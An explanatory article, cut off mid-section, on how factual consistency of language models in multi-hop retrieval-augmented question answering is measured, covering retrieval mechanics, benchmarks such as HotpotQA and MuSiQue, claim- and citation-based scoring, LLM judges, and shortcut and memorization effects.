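# Factual consistency of language models in multi-hop reasoning with retrieval, and how the gap to human experts is measured

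## What is multi-hop reasoning with retrieval, and what does factual consistency mean?

Multi-hop reasoning with retrieval is the task of answering a question by combining facts from two or more documents, where a search system supplies the documents and a language model writes the answer. An example is the question "Which drug trials used a dose that a later study found harmful?" An answer is factually consistent if everything in it follows from the documents the model received. Researchers measure how often models' answers are consistent and compare the scores with those of people, sometimes experts in the subject, who answer the same questions.

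A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the numbers inside the program, called its parameters, until the predictions are good. The parameters also come to store a great deal of factual knowledge, which is why a trained model can often name the capital of Portugal without looking it up. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) calls this store parametric memory. It stops changing when training ends, and a model that relies on it cannot point to the passage behind a right answer (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*). The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named by Lewis and colleagues, in which relevant documents are found first and added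 to the model's input before it answers.

### One question through a RAG system

Take a plain question: which team does the basketball player Buddy Hield play for?

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the document collection into passages short enough to rank and read. Lewis and colleagues split the December 2018 version of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists.

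When a question arrives, the system computes its embedding and ranks the passages by the inner product of each passage's embedding with the question's. This is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the passage with the largest sum comes first. An older method ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and its standard formula, BM25, is still widely used. Many systems use both methods, because embeddings can match paraphrases while word matching is more reliable for proper names and identifiers. Some then use a slower, more accurate model to reorder the top passages.

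The top few passages go into the model's input along with the question. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten passages in training. Their model read each one separately, and the system then combined the resulting probabilities. According to Tang and colleagues, the default now is to paste the passages into the prompt together. The model then generates an answer word by word. Ideally, one of the passages gives Hield's team and the model repeats it, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. The model can still draw on its parametric memory without any sign in the answer of where the words came from.

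### Why the second search has to wait

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give a harder relative of the same question: which team does the most valuable player (MVP) of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? The Diamond Head Classic is a college basketball tournament. By hand, the work goes like this:

1. Search for "2015 Diamond Head Classic MVP". The passage about the tournament comes up, and it names Buddy Hield.
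2. Search for "Buddy Hield team". The passage about the player comes up, and it gives his team as the Sacramento Kings.

Each step is called a hop and needs one fact. Here, the second hop also needs the answer to the first. A search with the original question will probably find the tournament passage, since the two share a rare name. The sentence about Hield's team describes a Bahamian professional who plays in the NBA. It shares almost nothing with the question, so there is no reason for it to rank above the pages of hundreds of other professionals. Only Hield's name distinguishes it, and that name is in the tournament passage, not the question.

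Splitting the question in advance does not solve this problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists such splitting as a normal part of building search queries, and it is useful. But the second half of this question becomes "Which team does that player play for?", and the player's name is unknown until the first passage has been read.

One answer is to alternate reading and searching. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, had a model write one sentence of reasoning, used that sentence as the next search query, added the new paragraphs to the input and repeated this for at most eight rounds. Their example is a question about the country that produced the roller coaster Lost Gravity. The page on the ride does not give the country, so the system first has to learn that a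 company called Mack Rides built it. With GPT-3 and a limit of 15 paragraphs in total, the share of needed paragraphs found was 11 to 23 percentage points higher with alternating search than with a single search, across four sets of questions. GPT-3 is long out of date, but better models face the same obstacle because it comes from the questions. Newer systems differ mostly in what controls the loop. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model itself decides whether to search again, what query to use, and when to stop.

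Some multi-hop questions don't form a chain. Yang and colleagues also collected comparison questions, such as whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Both names are in the question, so the two searches can run in either order or at the same time. Counting the musicians in each passage gives three for both bands, so the answer is yes.

Their results show this difference. They scored a 2018 reading model by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When the model received ten paragraphs that included both needed ones, it scored 59.1 on chained questions and 55.1 on comparisons. When a search had to find the paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles, its score fell to 30.4 on chained questions but only to 50.7 on comparisons. The absolute scores don't show how well current models perform, but the same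 model read the paragraphs both times, so most of the extra loss on chained questions must come from the search.

Some questions combine the two forms. Answering "Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*?" requires following a chain from each film to its director to the director's birth date, then comparing the two dates.

### The benchmarks and the three test conditions

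A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Multi-hop benchmarks usually also include gold evidence, the passages marked as containing the facts needed for the answer, and distractors, passages that look relevant but lack those facts. Three benchmarks built on Wikipedia recur throughout the research, and in November 2026 Tang and colleagues still counted multi-hop Wikipedia questions among the most widely used tests.

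HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Paid crowd workers wrote each question after reading two related Wikipedia paragraphs, and marked the sentences needed to answer it. In one version of the test, the model is given those two paragraphs shuffled among eight distractor paragraphs. In the other version, it must find the two paragraphs in Wikipedia.

2WikiMultihopQA is larger, with 192,606 questions, and was built more mechanically. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, filled question templates with facts that appear both in Wikipedia's text and in Wikidata, a database covering the same people and things. Each question therefore comes with the chain of facts that leads to its answer, for example that one earl was the son of a second, who was the son of a third.

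*MuSiQue* has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) made them by joining existing one-hop questions. They discarded pairs in which a model could answer the second question with the first answer blanked out, because such shortcuts undermine a test of multi-hop reasoning. A second version pairs every question with a copy that lacks the passages for one hop, and the correct response to the copy is abstention (declining to answer).

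Researchers can ask any of these questions under three conditions. With no documents, the model gets only the question and has to recall that Hield was the MVP and where he plays. With gold evidence, it gets the passages on the tournament and the player and only has to combine them. With retrieved evidence, it gets whatever the search returns, which might be the tournament passage and four passages about other tournaments. A failure with gold evidence suggests a problem with the model's reading or reasoning. If the model succeeds with gold evidence but fails with retrieved evidence, the problem is probably the search.

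The names of these conditions vary between papers. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) uses "No Context", "Gold Context" and "Iterative RAG", which is a version of the retrieved-evidence condition with repeated searches. *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "Oracle" for gold evidence and "Realistic" for retrieved evidence.

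The search also gets a score of its own. Hit@k is the share of questions whose needed document is among the top k results:

Hit@k = (questions whose needed document ranks k-th or higher) / (all questions)

Lee and colleagues tested nine embedding models on finding a specific biomedical paper from a description of something in it. The best model, voyage-3-large, ranked the right paper first for 67.3% of questions when it chose among 30 candidates. When it searched the full collection of 8,211 papers, it ranked the right paper first for 24.0% of questions (Hit@1) and in the top 50 for only 63.7% (Hit@50). So a Hit@k score means little without the size of the collection. It can also mislead on chained questions, which need several documents. A system that finds the tournament page but misses the player's page scores a hit without retrieving evidence for the answer.

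### Four things "consistent" can mean

Researchers call an answer consistent when the documents support it, when it matches the benchmark's reference answer, or when it is true. They also call a model consistent when it gives the same answer to a reworded question. One of these properties can easily hold without the others, as the Hield question shows.

HotpotQA uses a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017, when Hield played for the Sacramento Kings. He joined the Chicago Bulls in a September 2026 trade (Sports Illustrated, *Bulls-Hornets Trade Grades*, 2026). If a model reads the two gold passages today and answers "Sacramento Kings", its answer is false, even though the passages support it and it matches the reference. "Chicago Bulls" would be true, but it would count as wrong on the benchmark and nothing in the model's documents would support it.

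Now suppose the search finds only the tournament passage, and the model answers "Sacramento Kings" anyway. The benchmark counts that as correct. The passage never mentions Hield's professional team, so the second hop came from parametric memory and the answer is unsupported.

A language model with retrieval can sometimes answer correctly from memory when retrieval fails. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still got 11.8% of questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held clues without the exact words, so the share answered purely from memory could be lower.

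Stability under rewording is different again, because it can only be observed across several answers. Tang and colleagues describe a system called Rowen that asks models the same question in different wordings and languages, and searches for documents when the answers disagree. This is a sensible use of the measure, but stable answers aren't necessarily correct. A model that reads the 2017 passage every time will answer "Sacramento Kings" to every wording.

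Here, factual consistency means only that the documents given support every claim in the answer. Agreement with the reference answer is correctness. Researchers use related terms inconsistently. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of ways to grade the steps a model writes before its answer, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that "faithfulness" sometimes means agreement with the input and the earlier steps, and sometimes means that the written steps reflect what the model internally did. "Hallucination" can mean both nonsense and unsupported statements, or only unsupported statements. They call agreement with the question and the documents groundedness. Because "faithfulness" scores in two papers may measure different things, how each paper computed its score matters more than the label.

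### How errors add up over several hops

The more hops a question needs, the less likely a model is to get them all right. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others. In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues use this assumption to put the chance of getting all k hops right at no more than p to the power k. At 90% per hop, a model gets two hops right 81% of the time, three hops 73%, and four hops about 66%. To get 90% of four-hop questions right, it needs about 97.4% accuracy on each hop.

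The 90% here must be the success rate when the model starts the hop from the right place. A system that names the wrong MVP will then look up the wrong player, and reading that player's page correctly won't bring it any closer to the answer.

Trivedi and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that hops succeed or fail independently, but real hops probably don't. The hops of one question tend to share a subject, and if that subject is obscure and the collection covers it badly, all of them are hard at once. Failures then concentrate on the same questions. With four hops at 90% accuracy each, 60% of questions come out right if no two failures fall on the same question, and 90% do if the failures always coincide. Independence gives 66%, near the bottom of that range, so the formula is probably too pessimistic when hops share their difficulties. A system that can notice a bad search result and try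 again will also do better than the formula predicts.

A model can also skip hops. If it can guess the answer from the last step of a question alone, its chance of success does not shrink as the chain gets longer, so a good score on four-hop questions does not prove that it made all four hops.

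## How is factual consistency scored?

The easiest way to score an answer is to compare it with the benchmark's reference answer. This comparison doesn't use the documents, so it can measure correctness but not factual consistency. To measure consistency, a person or a program has to check whether the documents support each claim in the answer.

### Word overlap

Exact match gives an answer full marks if it is identical to the reference, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, and F1 combines the two:

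F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one. For the question about Buddy Hield's team, the reference answer is "Sacramento Kings". One model writes "He plays for the Kings, the NBA team in Sacramento." Without the two uses of "the", which are not counted, this answer has eight words. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/8, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 40 out of 100. Another model writes "LA Kings", which is an ice hockey team. It shares one word with the reference, and both are two words long, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 50. Exact match gives both answers zero.

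ROUGE, a family of measures from summarization research, works in a similar way. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. These measures suit longer references better, but adding the word "not" to a sentence hardly changes any of the scores.

Overlap works fairly well when the model answers with only a name or a date. Models and human experts both lose points when they answer in their own words. Some researchers only check whether the reference appears in the answer. That gives full marks to "He plays for the Sacramento Kings", but also to "He has never played for the Sacramento Kings."

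### An LLM judge with a reference answer

An LLM judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, then returns a verdict. It can distinguish between similar answers, such as a hockey team and a basketball team. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for FACTS Search, a Google test of 1,884 questions that models answer with a web search tool. About half are two-hop questions built from Wikipedia. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

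Models can rank differently depending on how "not attempted" answers are counted. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% of all questions right and declined 4.4%. Claude 4.5 Opus got 73.2% right and declined 16.9%, but on the questions it attempted, it was right slightly more often than Gemini (88.2% against 87.6%). Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

This kind of judge still doesn't see the documents, so an answer from parametric memory passes if it matches the reference.

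### Claims and citations

To score factual consistency directly, researchers split the answer into claims, each short enough to check separately, and test every claim against the documents:

claim support = supported claims / all claims

A language model usually both splits an answer into claims and tests them. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), for example, the model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only the supported ones count.

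Two well-known tools, RAGAS and VeriScore, differ mainly in what they test claims against, and how. RAGAS follows the method above, using a language model to list the statements in an answer and check each one against the retrieved passages. It needs no reference answer. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence, so its score is closer to a measure of truth than of consistency with the given documents. It also accounts for the number of claims, since otherwise a model could score well by writing one safe sentence.

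AlignScore uses a much smaller network trained to rate how well one text supports another. It cuts the documents into chunks, scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. This could be a problem for multi-hop answers, because a sentence that combines facts from two documents may have no single chunk that supports it.

Citations give another thing to check. Zhou, Liu and Dou (2025), in *How Credible Is an Answer From Retrieval-Augmented LLMs?*, compare the documents a model cites with the gold evidence:

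citation recall = gold documents cited / all gold documents

citation precision = gold documents cited / all documents cited

Both formulas compare only lists of documents, so a model can get full marks by citing the two gold passages after two false sentences. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of sentences that follow from the passages cited for them. They call this "self-consistency", but some other papers call a very similar measure "citation recall", so the formula is worth checking in each paper.

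An invented answer to the Hield question shows how much the methods can disagree. Suppose the model gets three passages. Passage 1 names Hield as the MVP of the 2015 tournament. Passage 2 describes him as a Bahamian who plays for the Sacramento Kings. Passage 3 is a distractor about another year's tournament, which was held in December. The model writes five sentences with one claim each.

| Claim | Passage cited | Do the passages support it? | True in December 2026? |
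|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy Hield was the MVP of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| He is from the Bahamas. | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| He plays for the Sacramento Kings. | 2 | Yes | No |
| He played college basketball for Oklahoma. | 1 | No | Yes |
| The tournament takes place every summer. | 3 | No | No |

The scores come out as follows.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 |
| Token F1 | 13 |
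| ROUGE-1, recall only | 100 |
| Reference appears in the answer | Yes |
| LLM judge with the reference | Correct |
| Claim support, against the passages (as in RAGAS) | 60% |
| Claim support, against the web (as in VeriScore) | 60% |
| Citation recall | 100% |
| Citation precision | 67% |
| Sentences that their cited passages support | 60% |
| Every claim supported | No |

Token F1 is low only because the answer has 29 words and the reference has two. The two claim-support scores are equal by coincidence. The passages support the outdated claim about the Kings but not the one about Oklahoma, while the web supports the Oklahoma claim but not the Kings one. AlignScore has no row because a trained network computes it, but with three of the five sentences supported, the score should be about 60.

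None of these methods checks whether supported claims add up to the right conclusion.

### Correctness and groundedness apart

Zhou and colleagues scored correctness and groundedness (their word for support from the references) separately on 500 questions from HotpotQA. To measure correctness, they had GPT-4 write out the reasoning for each question and pick two to four key facts that the answer depends on, and people removed the bad ones. Key-fact recall is the share of key facts that follow from the model's answer, and key-fact precision is the share of the answer's sentences that match a key fact. For example, one question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its key facts are that Derrickson is American, that Wood is American, and that they therefore share a nationality. One model described both men as American but still answered no, so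 its answer covered two of the three key facts.

Every model got five passages, including all the gold ones. ChatGPT had the best F1 on key facts, at 68.2, and a citation precision of 91.0%. ChatGLM2-6B came second on key facts with 55.5, but its citation precision was 3.4% and its citation recall 2.4%. It probably took useful facts from the passages but rarely cited them correctly. A correctness score alone would have ranked it above models that cited far better.

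The main finding was that models tend to make things up when the evidence is incomplete or noisy. ChatGPT's key-fact precision fell from 85.4% to 61.4% when it got only part of the gold evidence. The models all date from around 2023, so the numbers themselves are obsolete.

### FACTS Grounding

Newer models have been tested on FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's benchmark for whether long answers stick to a given document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 1,719 prompts, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each prompt has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens. The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. A multi-hop question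 needs consistency with several documents at once, so a good score here is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that a model will be consistent on multi-hop questions.

The judges first check whether the answer addresses the request, because a vague answer can be supported by the document and still be useless. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could write "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". Such answers count as failures. The judges then check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The final score is the percentage of answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

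Requiring the document to support every claim in an answer is strict. If an answer has ten claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the whole answer passes only 74% of the time. A model can therefore score in the seventies even when very few of its claims are unsupported.

The current version, Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. It keeps the prompts and replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on it. The table shows some of these models' scores on both Grounding v2 and FACTS Search, where the judge compares answers with a reference.

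| Model | Grounding v2 | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

The scores in the two columns are largely unrelated. OpenAI's o3 answered three quarters of the search questions correctly, but only about a third of its long answers were judged to be grounded. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on Search than Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), but scored five points lower on Grounding. The prompts differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of correctness and consistency, but it suggests that improving one doesn't automatically improve the other.

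When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the Grounding test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, as Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on AI benchmarks. The top score fell because the judges changed, not because models got worse, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

### How good are the judges?

Jacovi and colleagues tested the original judges' accuracy against human labels on about 400 answers, of which people had marked about 87% as grounded. With a plain prompt that asked for one verdict on the whole answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 82% of the time. A judge that passed every answer as grounded would have agreed about 87% of the time. Gemini passed 95% of the ungrounded answers. Other prompts worked better, and the team picked the best one for each of its three judges, but the judges still passed between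 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers.

The current judges are not obviously better. Cheng and colleagues checked them against human labels on 320 answers, and the counts here are calculated from their published accuracy, precision and recall. Of the 68 answers that people marked as ungrounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 and GPT-5 passed 22. Of the 252 answers that people considered grounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 42 and GPT-5 failed 69.

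If these error rates applied to every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2's 76.17% would be almost perfect. A model with no grounded answers would still score about 42%, yet o3 scored 36.2%. Some of o3's answers may have failed the check on the request instead, but the error rates probably vary between models, so nobody can simply correct the scores for them. A gap of a few points between two leading models is weak evidence about which is more consistent. The published margins of error, about two points either way, presumably cover only the choice of prompts and not the judges' mistakes.

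Judges may also favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias as their reason for using more than one judge. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third on Grounding in December 2025. Those rankings could be deserved or partly due to bias. Publishing each judge's scores separately would help to distinguish the two, because a biased judge should rate its own answers higher than the other judge does.

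The score also depends on what the judge reads. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, built a set of questions, about half of them multi-hop, on French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887. A historian marked 50 answers from a RAG system and accepted 20. An LLM judge then marked the same answers twice, once against a reference answer and once against the source documents.

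| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Agreement with the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the reference answer | 10 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 34 of 50 |
| Judge with the source documents | 20 of 20 | 16 of 30 | 34 of 50 |

Agreement with the historian is 68% in both cases, but the judge accepts too few answers when given the reference and too many when given the sources. The historian marked 40% of the answers correct, compared with 32% for the judge with the reference and 72% for the judge with the sources. A likely reason for the 72% is that the sources can support an answer that is incomplete or irrelevant, and Pellet and colleagues counted partly correct answers as incorrect. The exact rates are uncertain with one historian and 50 answers, but the difference between 16 and 36 accepted answers is too large to be explained by chance.

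Zhou and colleagues report better agreement with people. Ten experts rated answers to 50 questions, and the key-fact scores correlated with their ratings at 0.87 for precision and 0.88 for recall. Checking whether the reference appears in the answer gave a correlation of only 0.54. However, all three figures can be reproduced from the average scores of the five models tested, so each correlation is based on five points. Without ChatGPT, which scored well ahead of the rest, the key-fact correlations drop to roughly 0.4 and 0.5. Key facts still do better than matching the reference, but this is evidence about ranking models, and very little evidence about whether the score for a single answer is right.

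### Testing the same question without its evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if every judge were perfect. Most tests score each question and its documents in isolation. They include some questions with enough evidence and some without, but usually don't test the same question both ways. A model that answers everything does well when the evidence is sufficient, and a model that often abstains does well when it isn't, so neither result shows whether the model's behaviour depends on the evidence.

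PFaithBench, an October 2026 benchmark, asks every question twice, once with documents that contain the answer and once with a key piece of evidence missing. For the 1,000 multi-hop questions, taken from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the second version replaces one gold passage with an irrelevant one. The strict score is the share of pairs in which the model answers the first version correctly and abstains on the second.

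Of the 39 open-weight models tested, the largest with 70 billion parameters, 35 leaned towards answering when they should have abstained. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model from April 2026, answered 86.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it had the evidence, but got both halves right for only 16.6% of the pairs. With reasoning off, it answered 83.9% correctly with the evidence and got both halves right for 47.0% of the pairs. A test that always supplied enough evidence would have favoured the reasoning mode and missed its much lower score on pairs.

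Scoring the questions in pairs adds less than the paper suggests. In reasoning mode, the model abstained on 20.9% of the questions with missing evidence. Multiplying that by 86.1% gives 18.0%, close to the 16.6% measured from the pairs. Without reasoning, the same calculation gives 49.2%, compared with 47.0% from the pairs. The two separate rates therefore contain most of the information. Other tests lack the second rate, measured on questions similar enough for a fair comparison. The strongest closed models were not tested, so the results don't show how they would do.

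### Filtering claims to reach a target

Claim scores can also be used to change an answer. Conformal filtering removes claims that score below a cut-off, which is set so that a chosen share of answers, such as 95%, should contain only supported claims. Rehman and Yeh (September 2026) tried it on multi-hop RAG.

Their score for a claim c, given a question x and the retrieved documents d, is

R(c) = the largest value over all d of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)

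where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and negative products count as zero. A claim scores high if at least one document resembles both the question and the claim.

The procedure sets the cut-off using calibration questions whose claims already have labels. For each question, it finds the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim. Suppose the five claims about Hield score 0.72 (MVP), 0.61 (Kings), 0.55 (Oklahoma), 0.48 (Bahamas) and 0.30 (summer). The claim about Oklahoma is unsupported, so the cut-off must be just above 0.55, which also removes the supported claim about the Bahamas. After repeating this for all calibration questions, the procedure chooses a cut-off that is high enough for 95% of them. If new questions are like the calibration questions, about 95% of the filtered answers will then contain no unsupported claims.

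Rehman and Yeh tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, on 60 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Before filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of the answers contained only supported claims. With filtering at the 95% target, the share rose to between 95.80% and 97.20%.

That result is close to what the arithmetic guarantees. Each run used 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. With 30 calibration questions, the standard formula for a 95% target picks the highest of the 30 cut-offs, which should on average work for 30 out of 31 new questions, or 96.8%. It also means that one calibration question with a high-scoring unsupported claim sets the cut-off for all the others. The cost was less predictable:

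| Model and question set, 95% target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 8.35% | 22.00% | 90.83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 14.94% | 31.90% | 92.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 28.17% | 51.40% | 93.78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 5.16% | 10.80% | 78.48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 4.41% | 9.70% | 71.72% |
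| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 31.09% | 48.43% | 95.05% |

The filter removed between 69% and 96% of the claims. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. For GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, 97.20% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, but 89.20% were empty. Only about 8% of questions got a non-empty answer with no unsupported claims, compared with more than half without the filter, so the filter removed most of the good answers along with the bad ones.

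Stricter targets didn't always improve support much. When the target for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA rose from 80% to 95%, the share of claims kept fell from 53% to 5%, while the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 76.9% to 78.5%. The score is probably a large part of the problem. It measures whether a claim is on the right topic, and "Hield plays for the Chicago Bulls" is about as close to the passage on Hield as "Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings". A score that measured support directly might allow a much lower cut-off.

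Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and labelled their claims as supported or unsupported, for calibration as well as for the final results. If it labelled too many of its own unsupported claims as supported, the true share of fully supported answers is lower than reported, and the experiment could not detect this.

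## How much of a score comes from memory or shortcuts?

A correct answer to a multi-hop question shows that a model combined facts from the documents only if it had no easier way to find the answer. Often there is an easier way, because the model may have memorized the answer during training or may be able to infer it from a single passage.

In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three Alibaba models to name Denis Villeneuve's latest film from memory, without any documents. The two models trained in 2023 answered *Dune* (2021), while the one trained in 2024 correctly answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

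In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) describe a shortcut in a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. A model is supposed to identify the animal as the bonobo from the reserve's passage, then find its old name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the bonobo's passage. But only one of the ten passages describes an animal, so a model can ignore the reserve and still answer correctly.

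### Disconnected reasoning

HotpotQA had many shortcuts that let a system answer without combining passages. Min and colleagues built a model that reads each passage separately and takes the answer from the most promising one. It scored 67 F1, compared with 70 for the best multi-hop system they listed. They also tested graduate students on 200 chained questions with one of the passages needed for the answer hidden. The students scored 82 F1, while others who saw all ten passages scored 87.

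They then sorted 100 chained questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Another 26 contained redundant clues, so part of the question was enough, and 8 had only one hop to begin with. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. Harder distractors cut the one-passage model's score to 47, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.

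In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) called the general problem disconnected reasoning. A model does this when it uses nothing from one gold passage to select or interpret another. In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War began. If only one passage mentions a country's independence, the model can answer "India" without learning that the Cold War began in 1947. It can also find and cite the only passage that mentions the Cold War, so citing both correct passages doesn't prove that it connected the two facts.

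Their test for a question with two gold passages, the DiRe probe, works as follows:

1. Remove the first gold passage, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that passage back, remove the second one, and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident answer. If it is correct, the model could have answered by disconnected reasoning.

With n gold passages, there are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to split them into two groups, and success on any split counts.

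XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but according to the probe, only 17.5 of those points required connecting the passages. A much simpler model earned about as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress had come from better shortcuts.

The 17.5 is probably a low estimate, since a model that can answer without a passage may still use it when it's available. The probe also can't distinguish shortcuts from memory. If a model learned in training that Buddy Hield plays for the Sacramento Kings, removing the passage about him changes nothing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it matters more for current models, which have memorized far more facts than XLNet had.

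### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

MuSiQue tries to remove shortcuts while building its questions. It drops second questions that a model could guess with the first answer blanked out, which leaves only 26.5% of the candidates. It also drops first questions that a model could answer with no documents. It takes distractors from the gold passages of other questions so that they look like real evidence. Its training and test questions share no single-hop questions, answers or gold passages.

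These steps made shortcuts much less effective. In the MuSiQue paper, Trivedi and colleagues report that a one-passage model scored 32.0 F1 on the finished benchmark, but 59.2 without the filter and 85.1 without the separation of training and test questions. Without that separation, even a model that never saw the question scored 69.5.

| F1 score | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
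| Model sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model reads one passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

MuSiQue looks less resistant to disconnected reasoning when the probe score is taken as a share of the normal score. The type of model used for the probe normally scored 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, and the probe score was about 80% of the normal score on both. Models earn fewer points on MuSiQue through disconnected reasoning, but MuSiQue is also harder overall.

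### Newer models remember more

A fixed benchmark gets easier as models learn more, even if nobody trains on its questions. Lin and colleagues tested the same three Alibaba models, without documents, on film and sports questions written in March 2024. Accuracy on the film questions rose from 24% for the oldest model to 44% for the newest. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, it rose from 4% to 27%. General improvement could explain some of these gains, but probably not the jump on recent facts.

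Training-data contamination, in the narrow sense, means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training text. A model can also answer a question it has never seen because it knows the underlying facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found evidence of such prior knowledge on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Five other models from 2026 scored between 20% and 26%.

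The LiveBrowseComp team then wrote 335 new questions, each of which needed at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. None of the 11 models tested got even 2% right without tools. With search, their scores were much lower than on BrowseComp:

| Model, with search | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |

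People using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The new questions were therefore not harder for people, and memory probably explains much of the models' drop of 27 to 29 points. Obscurity could still lower models' scores more than people's. Models trained since the benchmark appeared in May 2026 may also have had some of the answers in their training data.

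### CRUMQs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, tried to block memory and shortcuts together. Their questions, called CRUMQs, come from an automatic pipeline that can start from any document collection:

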